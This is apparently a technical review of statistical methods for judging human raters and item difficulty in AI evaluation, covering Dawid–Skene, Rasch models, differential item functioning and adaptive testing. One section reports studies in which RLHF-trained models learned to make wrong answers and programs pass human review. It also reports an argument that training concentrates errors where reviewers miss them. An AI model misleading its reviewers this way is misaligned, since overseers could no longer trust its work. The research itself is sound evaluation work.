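Half of the answers are provisionally good, so the starting probability is 0.5. Ana and Ben accepted answer 10 and Cleo rejected it. The method compares how likely this pattern is in each case:

- if answer 10 is good: 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10
- if answer 10 is bad: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

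The probability that answer 10 is good is therefore 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. In the next round, the answer counts as 0.56 of a good answer and 0.44 of a bad one. This makes Ana and Ben look more lenient and Cleo more reliable, so the probability falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.21 in the third round and approaches zero in further rounds. The method correctly overrules the majority, because Ana and Ben had each accepted other answers that the remaining raters rejected.

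The method fails if Ana and Ben make the same mistakes. When both accept the same five bad answers, it estimates that they are never wrong and that Cleo rejects five of nine good answers. More rounds do not change this. The calculation assumes that raters err independently once the true class of the answer is fixed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states the same assumption when applying the method to automatic judges. A persuasive wrong answer misleads many raters at once, which violates this assumption.

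The verdicts also cannot show which class is the good one, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout, along with the error rates, fits the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* resolves this by choosing the labels that agree with the majority, which is reasonable only if raters are usually right. With just two raters, the data contain three independent frequencies, too few to determine the model's five unknowns.

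Answers with known labels help with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two automatic classifiers and used 400 human annotations to set the starting values. *VGGSounder* (2025) kept the labels of a trusted subset fixed throughout the calculation. Known labels do not help if quality varies continuously and the classes are too crude to describe it. *AGORA* shows that more data does not eliminate the method's error in that case.

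### Adding difficulty and severity

Dawid and Skene's method treats all bad answers as equally hard for a given rater, so it measures the raters but not the difficulty of each answer. Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty in 2009 with a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties):

P(correct verdict) = σ(αβ)

Here α is the rater's skill, β is how easy the answer is to judge, and σ is the logistic function from the Rasch model.

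| Rater's skill (α) | Easy answer (β = 1) | Hard answer (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.88 |

As β approaches zero, every rater's chance of being right approaches 0.5, the same as random guessing. If good and bad answers are equally common, each vote counts in proportion to αβ. If two raters with a skill of 0.5 accept the easy answer and one with a skill of 2 rejects it, the votes add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the probability that the answer is good is σ(−1), or 0.27.

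GLAD has a single skill value per rater, so it cannot distinguish a lenient rater from a strict one. It also cannot represent an answer that misleads most people, because in the model a rater with positive skill has at least a 50% chance of judging any answer correctly. If most raters accept a persuasive wrong answer, GLAD will probably classify it as good.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for comparisons between two answers. A rater prefers the first answer with probability σ(θ(r₁ − r₂)), where θ is the rater's commitment and r₁ and r₂ are the answers' true quality scores. The difference in quality plays the role of β, so a pair is hard to judge only when the two answers are almost equally good, and a mistake then does little harm. The formula leaves out the more dangerous case, in which one answer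 is much worse but raters cannot see why.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre developed in the 1980s, adds the rater's severity, s. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it can take the form P(accept) = σ(θ − b − s), where θ is now the ability of the model that wrote the answer and b is the difficulty of the prompt. If θ − b = 1, a lenient rater with s = −1 accepts 88% of the time, and a severe rater with s = 1 accepts only 50% of the time. A developer can use the estimated severities to compare answers that different raters judged, if the raters' assignments overlap enough to link them.

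b measures solving difficulty, or how hard it is for a model to earn acceptance on a prompt. Judging difficulty appears only indirectly, when verdicts on a prompt are more erratic than the statistical model predicts. A rater's severity is also measured only relative to the other raters. If all raters became equally more lenient, their verdicts could look as if every prompt had become easier.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

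In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans written by AI agents. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters tell one item from another, was negative. The average disagreement between experts on the same plan was larger than the difference between the two kinds of agent being compared. The paper suggests several possible explanations, including a poor rating form, too little training for the raters, real ambiguity, and plans of similar quality. Each calls for a different response, and the correlation alone cannot show which is right.

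For a developer deciding how to use people's time, the most important distinction is between four causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is hard to verify | Experts agree with one another and overturn many verdicts | More time, better sources or more expertise |
| The prompt is ambiguous | Written reasons show that raters understood the request differently | Clarify the prompt or the instructions |
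| The raters hold different values | Experts disagree too, and raters repeat their own verdicts later | Record the disagreement |
| The raters are careless | Raters contradict themselves and fail easy planted questions | Change the pay, or discount or replace the raters |

Only the first cause calls for more effort per rating than a careful rater would normally make. If prompt C does not say who the summary is for, raters given extra time will just apply their different standards more thoroughly. More time will not settle a difference in values either, such as the two doctors' disagreement over D. Nor does it ensure that a careless rater makes the normal effort, which is all that is needed in that case.

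Expert re-rating is the best test of whether an answer is hard to verify. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to 18 research-level mathematics questions. They agreed on 93.7% of comparisons about whether the final result was correct, but on only 66.7% about whether the logic was faulty. In some cases, the second grader had marked an answer wrong without knowing that a result it cited existed. A third grader could settle such a disagreement only if they knew the field better than the second.

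The expert should not see a model's verdict before giving their own. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered their disagreements with a model after seeing its judgement and, where available, its reasons. They deferred to the model more often when the topic was further from their specialty. Some may have learned something, but others may just have trusted a confident explanation.

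Repeat ratings help distinguish carelessness from differing values. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models the chance that a user prefers an answer from model A as 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where η is the user's attentiveness and μ is the share of attentive people who prefer A. A gets 60% of the votes if everyone is attentive and 60% prefer A, but also if everyone prefers A and attentiveness is 0.2, so vote totals cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking the same people again could help because attentive people with stable preferences would nearly always repeat their choice, whereas the inattentive group would do so only about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if they did not remember their first choice.

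Raters' written reasons can reveal an ambiguous prompt or differences that don't show in the scores. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes gave a chatbot's answer the same score for different reasons. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. Agreement based on such features is weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. A reviewer can also check whether each mistake came from the person or from a faulty prompt or answer key. For Kelly and colleagues' easy prompts, the reviewer attributed 244 of 248 wrong human answers to the person. Those people were solving problems, but the same kind of review would work for raters' verdicts.

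Planted questions are items with known answers that the developer mixes in with ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues recommend questions that look like the rest of the work and have unambiguous answers. As candidates, they select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and they suggest that experts then check them. Among the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most certain, it matched the human preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

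In an experiment with 90 online annotators, Liu and colleagues compared these realistic planted questions with a common attention check that tells the rater to select a particular option. For each type, they separated annotators who answered every planted question correctly from those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary questions when they were separated using the realistic questions, so the realistic questions were better at identifying careful annotators. Their theory also predicts that raters who get a bonus for passing will reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. Adding planted questions therefore improves monitoring more slowly than standard statistics would suggest.

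The questions mainly test attention because their answers are so clear. A conscientious layperson could pass all of them and still accept a wrong dose in an answer to D. To measure skill on hard material, the developer needs to plant errors that are hard to spot.

### How accurate raters are when the truth is known

The largest of these tests, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online workers check 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The paper compared their ratings with labels from more careful human raters. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least certain, the majority's accuracy fell to 71.3%. An AI system's uncertainty may therefore help find answers that people will misjudge, although the AI was even less accurate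 on those sentences (60.5%).

These figures also depend on the raters' experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers attribute the rise to practice, though some weaker raters may also have left. In either case, a developer should measure how hard prompts are to judge with the raters who will judge them.

Longer and more technical material is harder to judge, even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each expert had published in the field, proposed six research questions and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were planted and had known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to contain an error,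 for example by reversing cause and effect. The experts knew that the work included hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

The experts judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained an error, so even if the experts misjudged every true claim, they must have misjudged about a quarter of the false ones. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which the experts reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. The experts also had more chances to examine the claims, so the rise can't be attributed to AI assistance alone. But it suggests that many of the original mistakes came from failing to find the relevant evidence rather than failing to understand it.

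Checking a score can be as difficult as checking a report. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Some of the scores contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, changed the model that wrote the answers. They further trained two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or an imitation of it. The reward for passage questions came from models of human judgements, either on that task or on general chatbot answers. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

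Raters then judged answers from before and after this training. The 35 raters for the passage questions had three minutes per answer, and the ten programming students had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
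|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, but people approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, raters were right less than half the time, which GLAD cannot represent for raters with positive skill. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

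The short time limit probably made the raters less accurate. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's systems. Comparing the rates before and after training is more informative, because the raters had the same time limit both times.

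These studies do not give a single curve of rater accuracy against difficulty, because they used different raters, time limits and shares of wrong answers. Such a curve would require the same raters to judge answers at several known difficulty levels under the same conditions.

### Time taken and stated confidence

Rating time, which developers usually record, is an unreliable measure of difficulty. The drift-diffusion calculation earlier gave the shortest decision times for both nearly hopeless and nearly obvious items. A quick verdict may mean that the answer was easy to judge, that the rater gave up, or that the rater was careless.

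The time people spend on a task can reveal little about how hard it is. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), participants solved tasks rather than judging answers. They took an average of 9.2 seconds to combine partial answers and were right 97.3% of the time. They took 11.0 seconds to decide whether a question was simple or complex, but were right only 67.9% of the time. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes.

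Raters' confidence was also misleading. After training, raters of the passage questions more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. If the developer gave more weight to confident raters, which AISI lists as an option, these mistakes would count for more.

The payment scheme makes the confidence figures for programming hard to interpret. A verdict given at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, one given at 75% earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty but only $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities. A developer who wants to use confidence should pay raters so that honest reports earn the most on average, and compare raters' confidence with their accuracy on hard planted questions.

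Raters' doubts can still be useful when they are recorded on a scale. In *EduPanel*, the experts rated their agreement with planted errors at 2.73 on average, compared with 3.85 for correct AI scores. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) than when it was right (17%), so a developer who looked only at the final ratings would miss most of these doubts.

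### Why mistakes collect where reviewers miss them

Wen and colleagues' results fit a broader argument that Bowkis and colleagues made in May 2026. They focus on AI agents that do alignment research, which involves many of the "fuzzy" tasks described earlier. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the mistakes they notice become rarer, while those they miss earn the same reward as correct work. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

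Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to prompt D, half of them obviously wrong and half with a plausible but wrong dose. The layperson from the previous section, who accepts 5% of the obvious kind and 60% of the plausible kind, would accept 2.5 obvious ones and 30 plausible ones. If training keeps the accepted answers and replaces the rejected ones with good answers, 32.5 wrong answers remain, and 92% of them are the plausible kind. The rater would accept about 56% of these, up from about 33% before training. The model has improved and the rater's skill is unchanged, but the remaining mistakes are harder to catch on average.

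Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also seek approval, but argue that training optimises AI-generated work for it more strongly. They also expect hidden mistakes for other reasons. AI agents may make errors that people don't think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Some of the agents' arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to evaluate at all. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's mistakes, so several results that seem independent can be wrong for the same reason.

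The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the central step of the argument. The trained models' wrong programs could pass all the tests that raters wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, and that the problem is less severe where a reliable answer key exists.

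Newer evidence points the same way but relies mostly on automatic raters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to judge answers with their explanations. One test used wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that the raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. When shown the explanation, the raters recognised 71.7% of these answers as wrong if they came from Tulu 3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, but only 60.2% if they came from the model after preference training with DPO. Across seven models, wrong answers from stronger models also tended to be harder to detect. This may be partly because stronger models fail on harder questions, although the measure partly adjusts for that by separating answers that were easy to judge without an explanation from those that were hard.

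The paper's human study was much smaller, with nineteen students and about 150 judgements in each condition. The students judged 83.6% of answers to competition mathematics problems correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The study suggests that explanations gave these students little help, but it did not test whether stronger models mislead people more.

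How far this has gone in current systems is uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in today's AI-generated research are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect that to change as tasks become harder to verify. To test this, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts cannot, so that the expert's verdict can serve as ground truth.

How hard an answer is to judge therefore depends on the model that wrote it, as well as on the prompt and the rater. A layperson may reliably catch one model's mistakes on D but miss another's, even if both models are wrong equally often. To measure this difficulty for a new model, the developer needs expert verdicts on a fresh sample of its answers, including enough wrong ones to estimate how often raters miss them. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, an expert would have to check about 200 answers to find ten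 wrong ones.

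## Testing whether a prompt is differently hard for models and for people

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) compared 931 high school students with six chatbots on the same chemistry test. On one question about a diagram of particles, 92% of the students' answers were right but only 48% of the chatbots'. The chatbots did slightly better than the students on the test as a whole (76% against 71%), so the gap is probably due to this question being unusually hard for them rather than to a general weakness in chemistry.

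Psychometricians call a plain difference in success rates *impact*. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference that remains when test-takers have equal ability, so an item shows DIF if P(correct | θ, person) differs from P(correct | θ, model) at some ability θ. Test publishers look for DIF mainly to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording is hard for students still learning the language. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, points out that DIF alone does not make an item unfair, because the item may require an extra skill that belongs in the test. A developer can use DIF between people and models to find prompts whose difficulty for people is a misleading guide to their difficulty for models.

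### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe the procedure that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, uses to detect DIF. It sorts test-takers into strata by their total score, compares the two groups within each stratum, and combines the results into a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(R₁F₀/N) / Σ(F₁R₀/N)

The sums run over the strata. R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of people who got the item right and wrong, F₁ and F₀ are the corresponding numbers for models, and N is the number of test-takers in the stratum. If α is 1, people and models with similar scores do equally well on the item. If α is above 1, people do better on it than models with similar scores.

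Suppose that 100 people and 100 models take a mathematics test that includes prompt B, the competition problem, with these invented results:

| Stratum | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 24 | 56 | 2 | 18 |
| High scorers | 16 | 4 | 40 | 40 |

Overall, 40% of the people and 42% of the models solve B, so it seems about equally hard for both. But people do much better within each stratum, by 30% to 10% among low scorers and by 80% to 50% among high scorers. The overall rates hide this because most of the models are high scorers. The common odds ratio is

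α = (24 × 18/100 + 16 × 40/100) / (2 × 56/100 + 40 × 4/100) = 10.72/2.72 = 3.94

At equal ability, the odds of a right answer are almost four times as high for a person as for a model.

ETS converts α to a delta scale, Δ = −2.35 ln(α), on which zero means no DIF and negative values mean that the item is harder for the second group, here the models. It then sorts items into three categories:

| Category | Rule |
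|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Δ is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (moderate) | Everything between A and C |
| C (large) | Δ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 |

For prompt B, Δ is −3.22 with a standard error of about 1.1. This estimate is roughly two standard errors below −1, so B belongs in category C.

An item in category A may still have DIF that the test missed. *DIF detection* summarises a 1989 comparison in which the Mantel–Haenszel test found differences between male and female test-takers with 1,000 people per group but did not find them with 100. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. Most developers have results from fewer than 100 unrelated models, so they are likely to miss moderate DIF.

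### Logistic regression

The odds ratio in the example was similar in both strata (3.9 and 4.0), which is called uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the gap between the groups changes with ability and may even reverse. Briggs illustrates this with two groups that have the same difficulty parameter, 0, but discriminations of 1.5 and 0.6:

| Ability | Success rate, discrimination 1.5 | Success rate, discrimination 0.6 |
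|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

A common odds ratio averages over these opposite gaps and may come out close to 1. Logistic regression can detect them because it lets the gap depend on ability:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

S is the test-taker's score on the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The analyst fits the formula three times, first with S alone, then with G added, and finally with the product SG as well. If adding G improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF. If adding SG improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

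### Comparing separate calibrations

A developer who has item response theory difficulties for people and for models can compare them once they are on the same scale. Separate calibrations have different zero points, so aligning them requires anchor items, which the developer assumes are equally hard for both groups.

Suppose that three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 logits for people and −2, −1 and 0 logits for models. The models' scale is then one logit lower. If prompt B has a difficulty of 0.5 logits for people and 1.0 for models, the uncorrected difference is 0.5 logits, and adding the one-logit scale difference gives the true shift of 1.5. Under the Rasch model, the shift equals ln(α), so the ETS threshold for large DIF, 1.5 on the delta scale, corresponds to 0.64 logits.

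### A shift that affects every item is invisible

The Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression also depend on anchors, because matching people with models on total score is fair only if the scored items are, on balance, equally hard for both. The answers alone cannot confirm that they are. The Rasch model uses only the difference θ − b, so making every item one logit harder for models would look the same as making the models one logit less able, and no item would show DIF. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis.

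Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found such a general shift: ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian exam. If a developer ran a DIF test on answers from simulated students with this fault, the test would attribute the part of the error shared across items to high ability.

The choice of anchors matters even when only some items shift. For example, a test might have equal numbers of text and diagram questions, and relative to the text questions, the diagram questions might be 2 logits harder for models than for people.

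| Anchors | Text questions | Diagram questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | No DIF | 2 logits harder for models |
| Diagram questions | 2 logits easier for models | No DIF |
| All questions | 1 logit easier for models | 1 logit harder for models |

All three rows describe the same answers equally well. The answers determine only the contrast between the two kinds of question, which is 2 logits in every row.

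A common remedy, called refinement, is to drop the flagged items from the matching score and run the test again. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF favors the same group but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) also dispute the assumption that refinement always gives more accurate results. In the example above, refinement might leave either kind of question as the anchors, depending on which items the test flagged first.

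### Students and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld and colleagues used two exams: the chemistry test with 22 items, and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam with 40 items and more than 4,800 human test-takers. They had older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take each exam 20 times, which gave 120 sets of chatbot answers. Logistic regression flagged ten items on each exam. Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry items. The table shows some of those items.

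| Item | What it involves | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | What happens when salt dissolves | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | Concentration through several changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| 6 | A particle diagram that leaves out the solvent | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | A calculation from gas volume to mass | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" | 78% | 37% |

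According to the experts, the chatbots did well on items where students often hold a misconception, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms. They did badly on diagrams, long calculations, and wording with an unstated implication. In item 15, for example, test-takers had to realise that equal conditions make the volumes proportional to the amounts of gas. These explanations are plausible but weakly tested, because the experts already knew which group each item favoured and did not check unflagged items for the same features.

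To estimate the rate of false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. Logistic regression flagged no items on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three items in more than 10% of the runs, and all three did little to separate strong students from weak ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend testing only items whose correlation with the score on the rest of the test is at least 0.20.

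This check probably makes the method look too reliable. The randomly chosen students answered independently, but 20 runs of one chatbot tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the 120 sets of chatbot answers count for closer to six independent test-takers than 120. One model's quirk, repeated across its 20 runs, can look like a property of chatbots in general.

The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged all 20 of the items that regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. Zeinfeld and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that Mantel–Haenszel is noisy, but a swapped sign in the analysis is more likely, because noise would reverse only some of the directions. The raw chemistry scores in the table also agree with the regression.

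### Can any item serve as an anchor between people and models?

When comparing two groups of people, it is often reasonable to assume that most items are sound anchors. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied more than 42,000 English and mathematics items from American state tests, and only about 6% had an absolute Δ of 1 or more between girls and boys. With nearly the same threshold, Zeinfeld and colleagues' Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items when comparing students with chatbots. The comparison between the two studies is rough, since the state tests followed fairness guidelines and the chemistry figure includes some false alarms, but a gap this large suggests that DIF is the norm between people and models.

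Other studies make it hard to say which items would be safe to use as anchors. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions whose answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about as well on these as on the others. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), which used the GRE, an American graduate admission test, people got fewer questions right as the labelled difficulty rose, but the models showed no clear decline. Using easy GRE questions as anchors would therefore make the hard ones seem to favour models, and using hard ones would make the easy ones seem to favour people.

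The best candidates for anchors may be newly written problems in plain text, with no diagram, no implied meaning and no answer that a model could have memorised. Removing these known sources of DIF does not establish that the problems are equally hard for models and people, because any statistical test of a proposed anchor needs other anchors. The idea of equal ability is also doubtful, since a person and a model with the same total score may have earned it in quite different ways. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people and AI systems on quiz questions, argues that a single scale of skill is too limiting and gives each test-taker several.

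Nobody has yet identified an anchor, meaning an item known to be equally hard for people and language models. A developer can still measure contrasts, such as how much harder diagrams are than text for each group, because these do not depend on anchors. But a claim that a single prompt is "two logits harder for models" holds only relative to the other items on the test.

### The same question in another language

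Anchors should be easier to find when the same models answer the same questions in two languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 models on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Their selection from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, has 400 questions in seven languages.

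They estimated Rasch difficulties separately for each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, and tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

| Benchmark | Tested items with DIF, average | Range across languages | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

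A shift of 1.14 logits lowers a success rate from 50% to 24%, and a shift of 1.50 lowers it to 18%. Both averages are far above the 0.64 logits that ETS counts as large. They are somewhat inflated because they ignore the direction of each shift, so errors in the estimated difficulties add up instead of cancelling.

On MGSM, the 48.3% is a share of the 187 items tested for each language. If the 63 anchor items show no DIF, the share of the whole benchmark is about 36%. On Global MMLU, Swahili raises the average because it has DIF on 69% of items, while the other five languages average 24%.

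Dhar and colleagues selected the anchors for their stability in the same data, so the anchors were bound to look stable. If translation into Swahili made every question harder, including the anchors, this would appear in the analysis as lower ability in Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages.

In science subjects, the order of items from easy to hard was more consistent across languages than in other subjects, yet STEM questions had the highest rate of DIF (45%). Two difficulty rankings may therefore broadly agree even when many individual items shift. A difficulty label from the English version of a prompt is weak evidence of how hard the Swahili version is, even for the same model. There is even less reason to expect a label based on people's results to hold for a model.

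### A flagged item may be working as intended

An item that a test flags may contain a mistake. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that 87% of students answered correctly and GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of its attempts. The researchers traced the failure to the English translation they had given the model, so the right response is to correct the wording.

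Maeda and Lu's results suggest that such faults are often not the explanation. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text, for eight pairs of student groups, and calculated how much each word contributed to the prediction. Many of the influential words named parts of the curriculum, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation". Words that predicted an advantage for girls tended to come from writing questions. Among students with the same total score, girls may be better at writing and boys at other parts of the test. Since writing questions are a minority, they are the ones that show DIF, although the test is supposed to measure writing.

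A few words pointed to possible bias. The phrase "dog walks" in one question favoured students without disabilities, perhaps because some students with disabilities have trouble walking. Names such as "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White students. Other words, such as "two" and "for", had no obvious connection to bias. Maeda and Lu warn that the links are correlations, so deleting a word may not change the DIF. The items had been written to avoid bias, so real faults were probably rarer than they would be in a new set of prompts.

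The chemistry diagrams are a similar case. Reading them is part of chemistry, so deleting those items because they show DIF would remove evidence of a real weakness in the chatbots. Keeping them and reporting the diagram results separately is more useful.

### Where human difficulty labels mislead

Suppose a developer has time to check the chatbots' answers to only half of the 22 chemistry items and picks the 11 that students found hardest. The success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues published imply that these items account for 46% of the chatbots' errors, slightly less than the 50% expected from a random half. The 11 items with the lowest chatbot success rates account for 89%. Across all 22 items, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is about −0.07, so the students' results are almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

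This is one short test with many diagrams, and half of the chatbots were older versions. Human labels may do better elsewhere. In the earlier probe experiments on competition mathematics, human and model difficulty overlapped more, though the overlap shrank as the model reasoned for longer. On the chemistry test, however, item 6 would be labeled "easy" because 92% of students solved it. A reviewer guided by that label would probably skip it, even though the chatbots got it wrong half the time.

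Items with large DIF therefore deserve a separate check, in which the developer samples the model's answers and scores them directly. This advice is partly circular, because calculating an item's DIF requires scored answers from models. If those answers came from the same model, its success rate already shows where it fails, and the DIF test adds little. The test is more useful when the answers came from other models, or when the flagged items share a feature that a developer can recognise in new prompts, such as a diagram, a translated text or an obscure fact.

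Recognising such features automatically is still unreliable. Maeda and Lu's model explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared, even though it was trained on tens of thousands of items for most groups. No comparable collection of items exists for comparing people with language models. Until then, a developer could score a small sample of the model's answers for each recognisable kind of prompt, including the kinds that people find easy.

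Raters score the answers to prompts C (the summary) and D (the medical question), which adds another possible source of DIF. If raters are stricter with answers they believe an AI wrote, but only on medical questions, D will seem harder for models than for people even when the models' answers are just as good. Hiding who wrote each answer reduces this risk. The test would not detect a bias against AI answers that applied equally to every prompt, just as it would not detect any other general shift.

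## Choosing the next item: adaptive testing

A developer learns little about a model's ability from an item that the model is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. Adaptive testing avoids such items by choosing each next one based on the answers so far. *Position* notes that the GRE and the Duolingo language test already work this way. The method requires a bank of calibrated items, each with a known difficulty b and discrimination a.

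### The loop, step by step

The test starts with a provisional ability estimate, usually 0, the average of the calibration models. Its initial standard error is 1, the standard deviation of abilities on this scale. A program selects the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate, scores the model's answer, and recalculates the estimate from all the answers so far. It repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

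Here is the start of an invented test in which every item has a discrimination of 2:

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Right | 0.43 | 0.51 |

To choose the next item, the program compares their Fisher information, which measures how much an answer is expected to narrow the ability estimate. For the two-parameter model it is

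I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a right answer at the current estimate.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information at a = 1 | Information at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

An item with a = 2 at the test-taker's level provides information of 1.0, about five times the 0.20 from an item with a = 1 that is one unit away. When both items are two units away, the item with a = 2 is less informative because its outcome is almost certain.

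Information from independent items adds up, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The starting distribution contributes 1 to this total. A standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25, which takes 24 items that give 1.0 each or about 122 that give 0.20 each.

The usual stopping rule ends the test once the standard error falls below a chosen threshold. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, set the threshold at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. When they tested one model repeatedly during its training, the test needed about 20 items at the start and more than 80 midway. A fixed length would have used more items than necessary at the start or given too imprecise an estimate midway.

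### How much the loop saves

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS and calibrated it on five benchmarks, each with answers from more than 3,000 models. ATLAS gives each model between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-item test of everyday common sense, they report that 41 items were enough to estimate a model's full-test ability with an average error of 0.157. An earlier version of the experiment had almost the same result (0.154), while 100 random items gave an error of 0.231.

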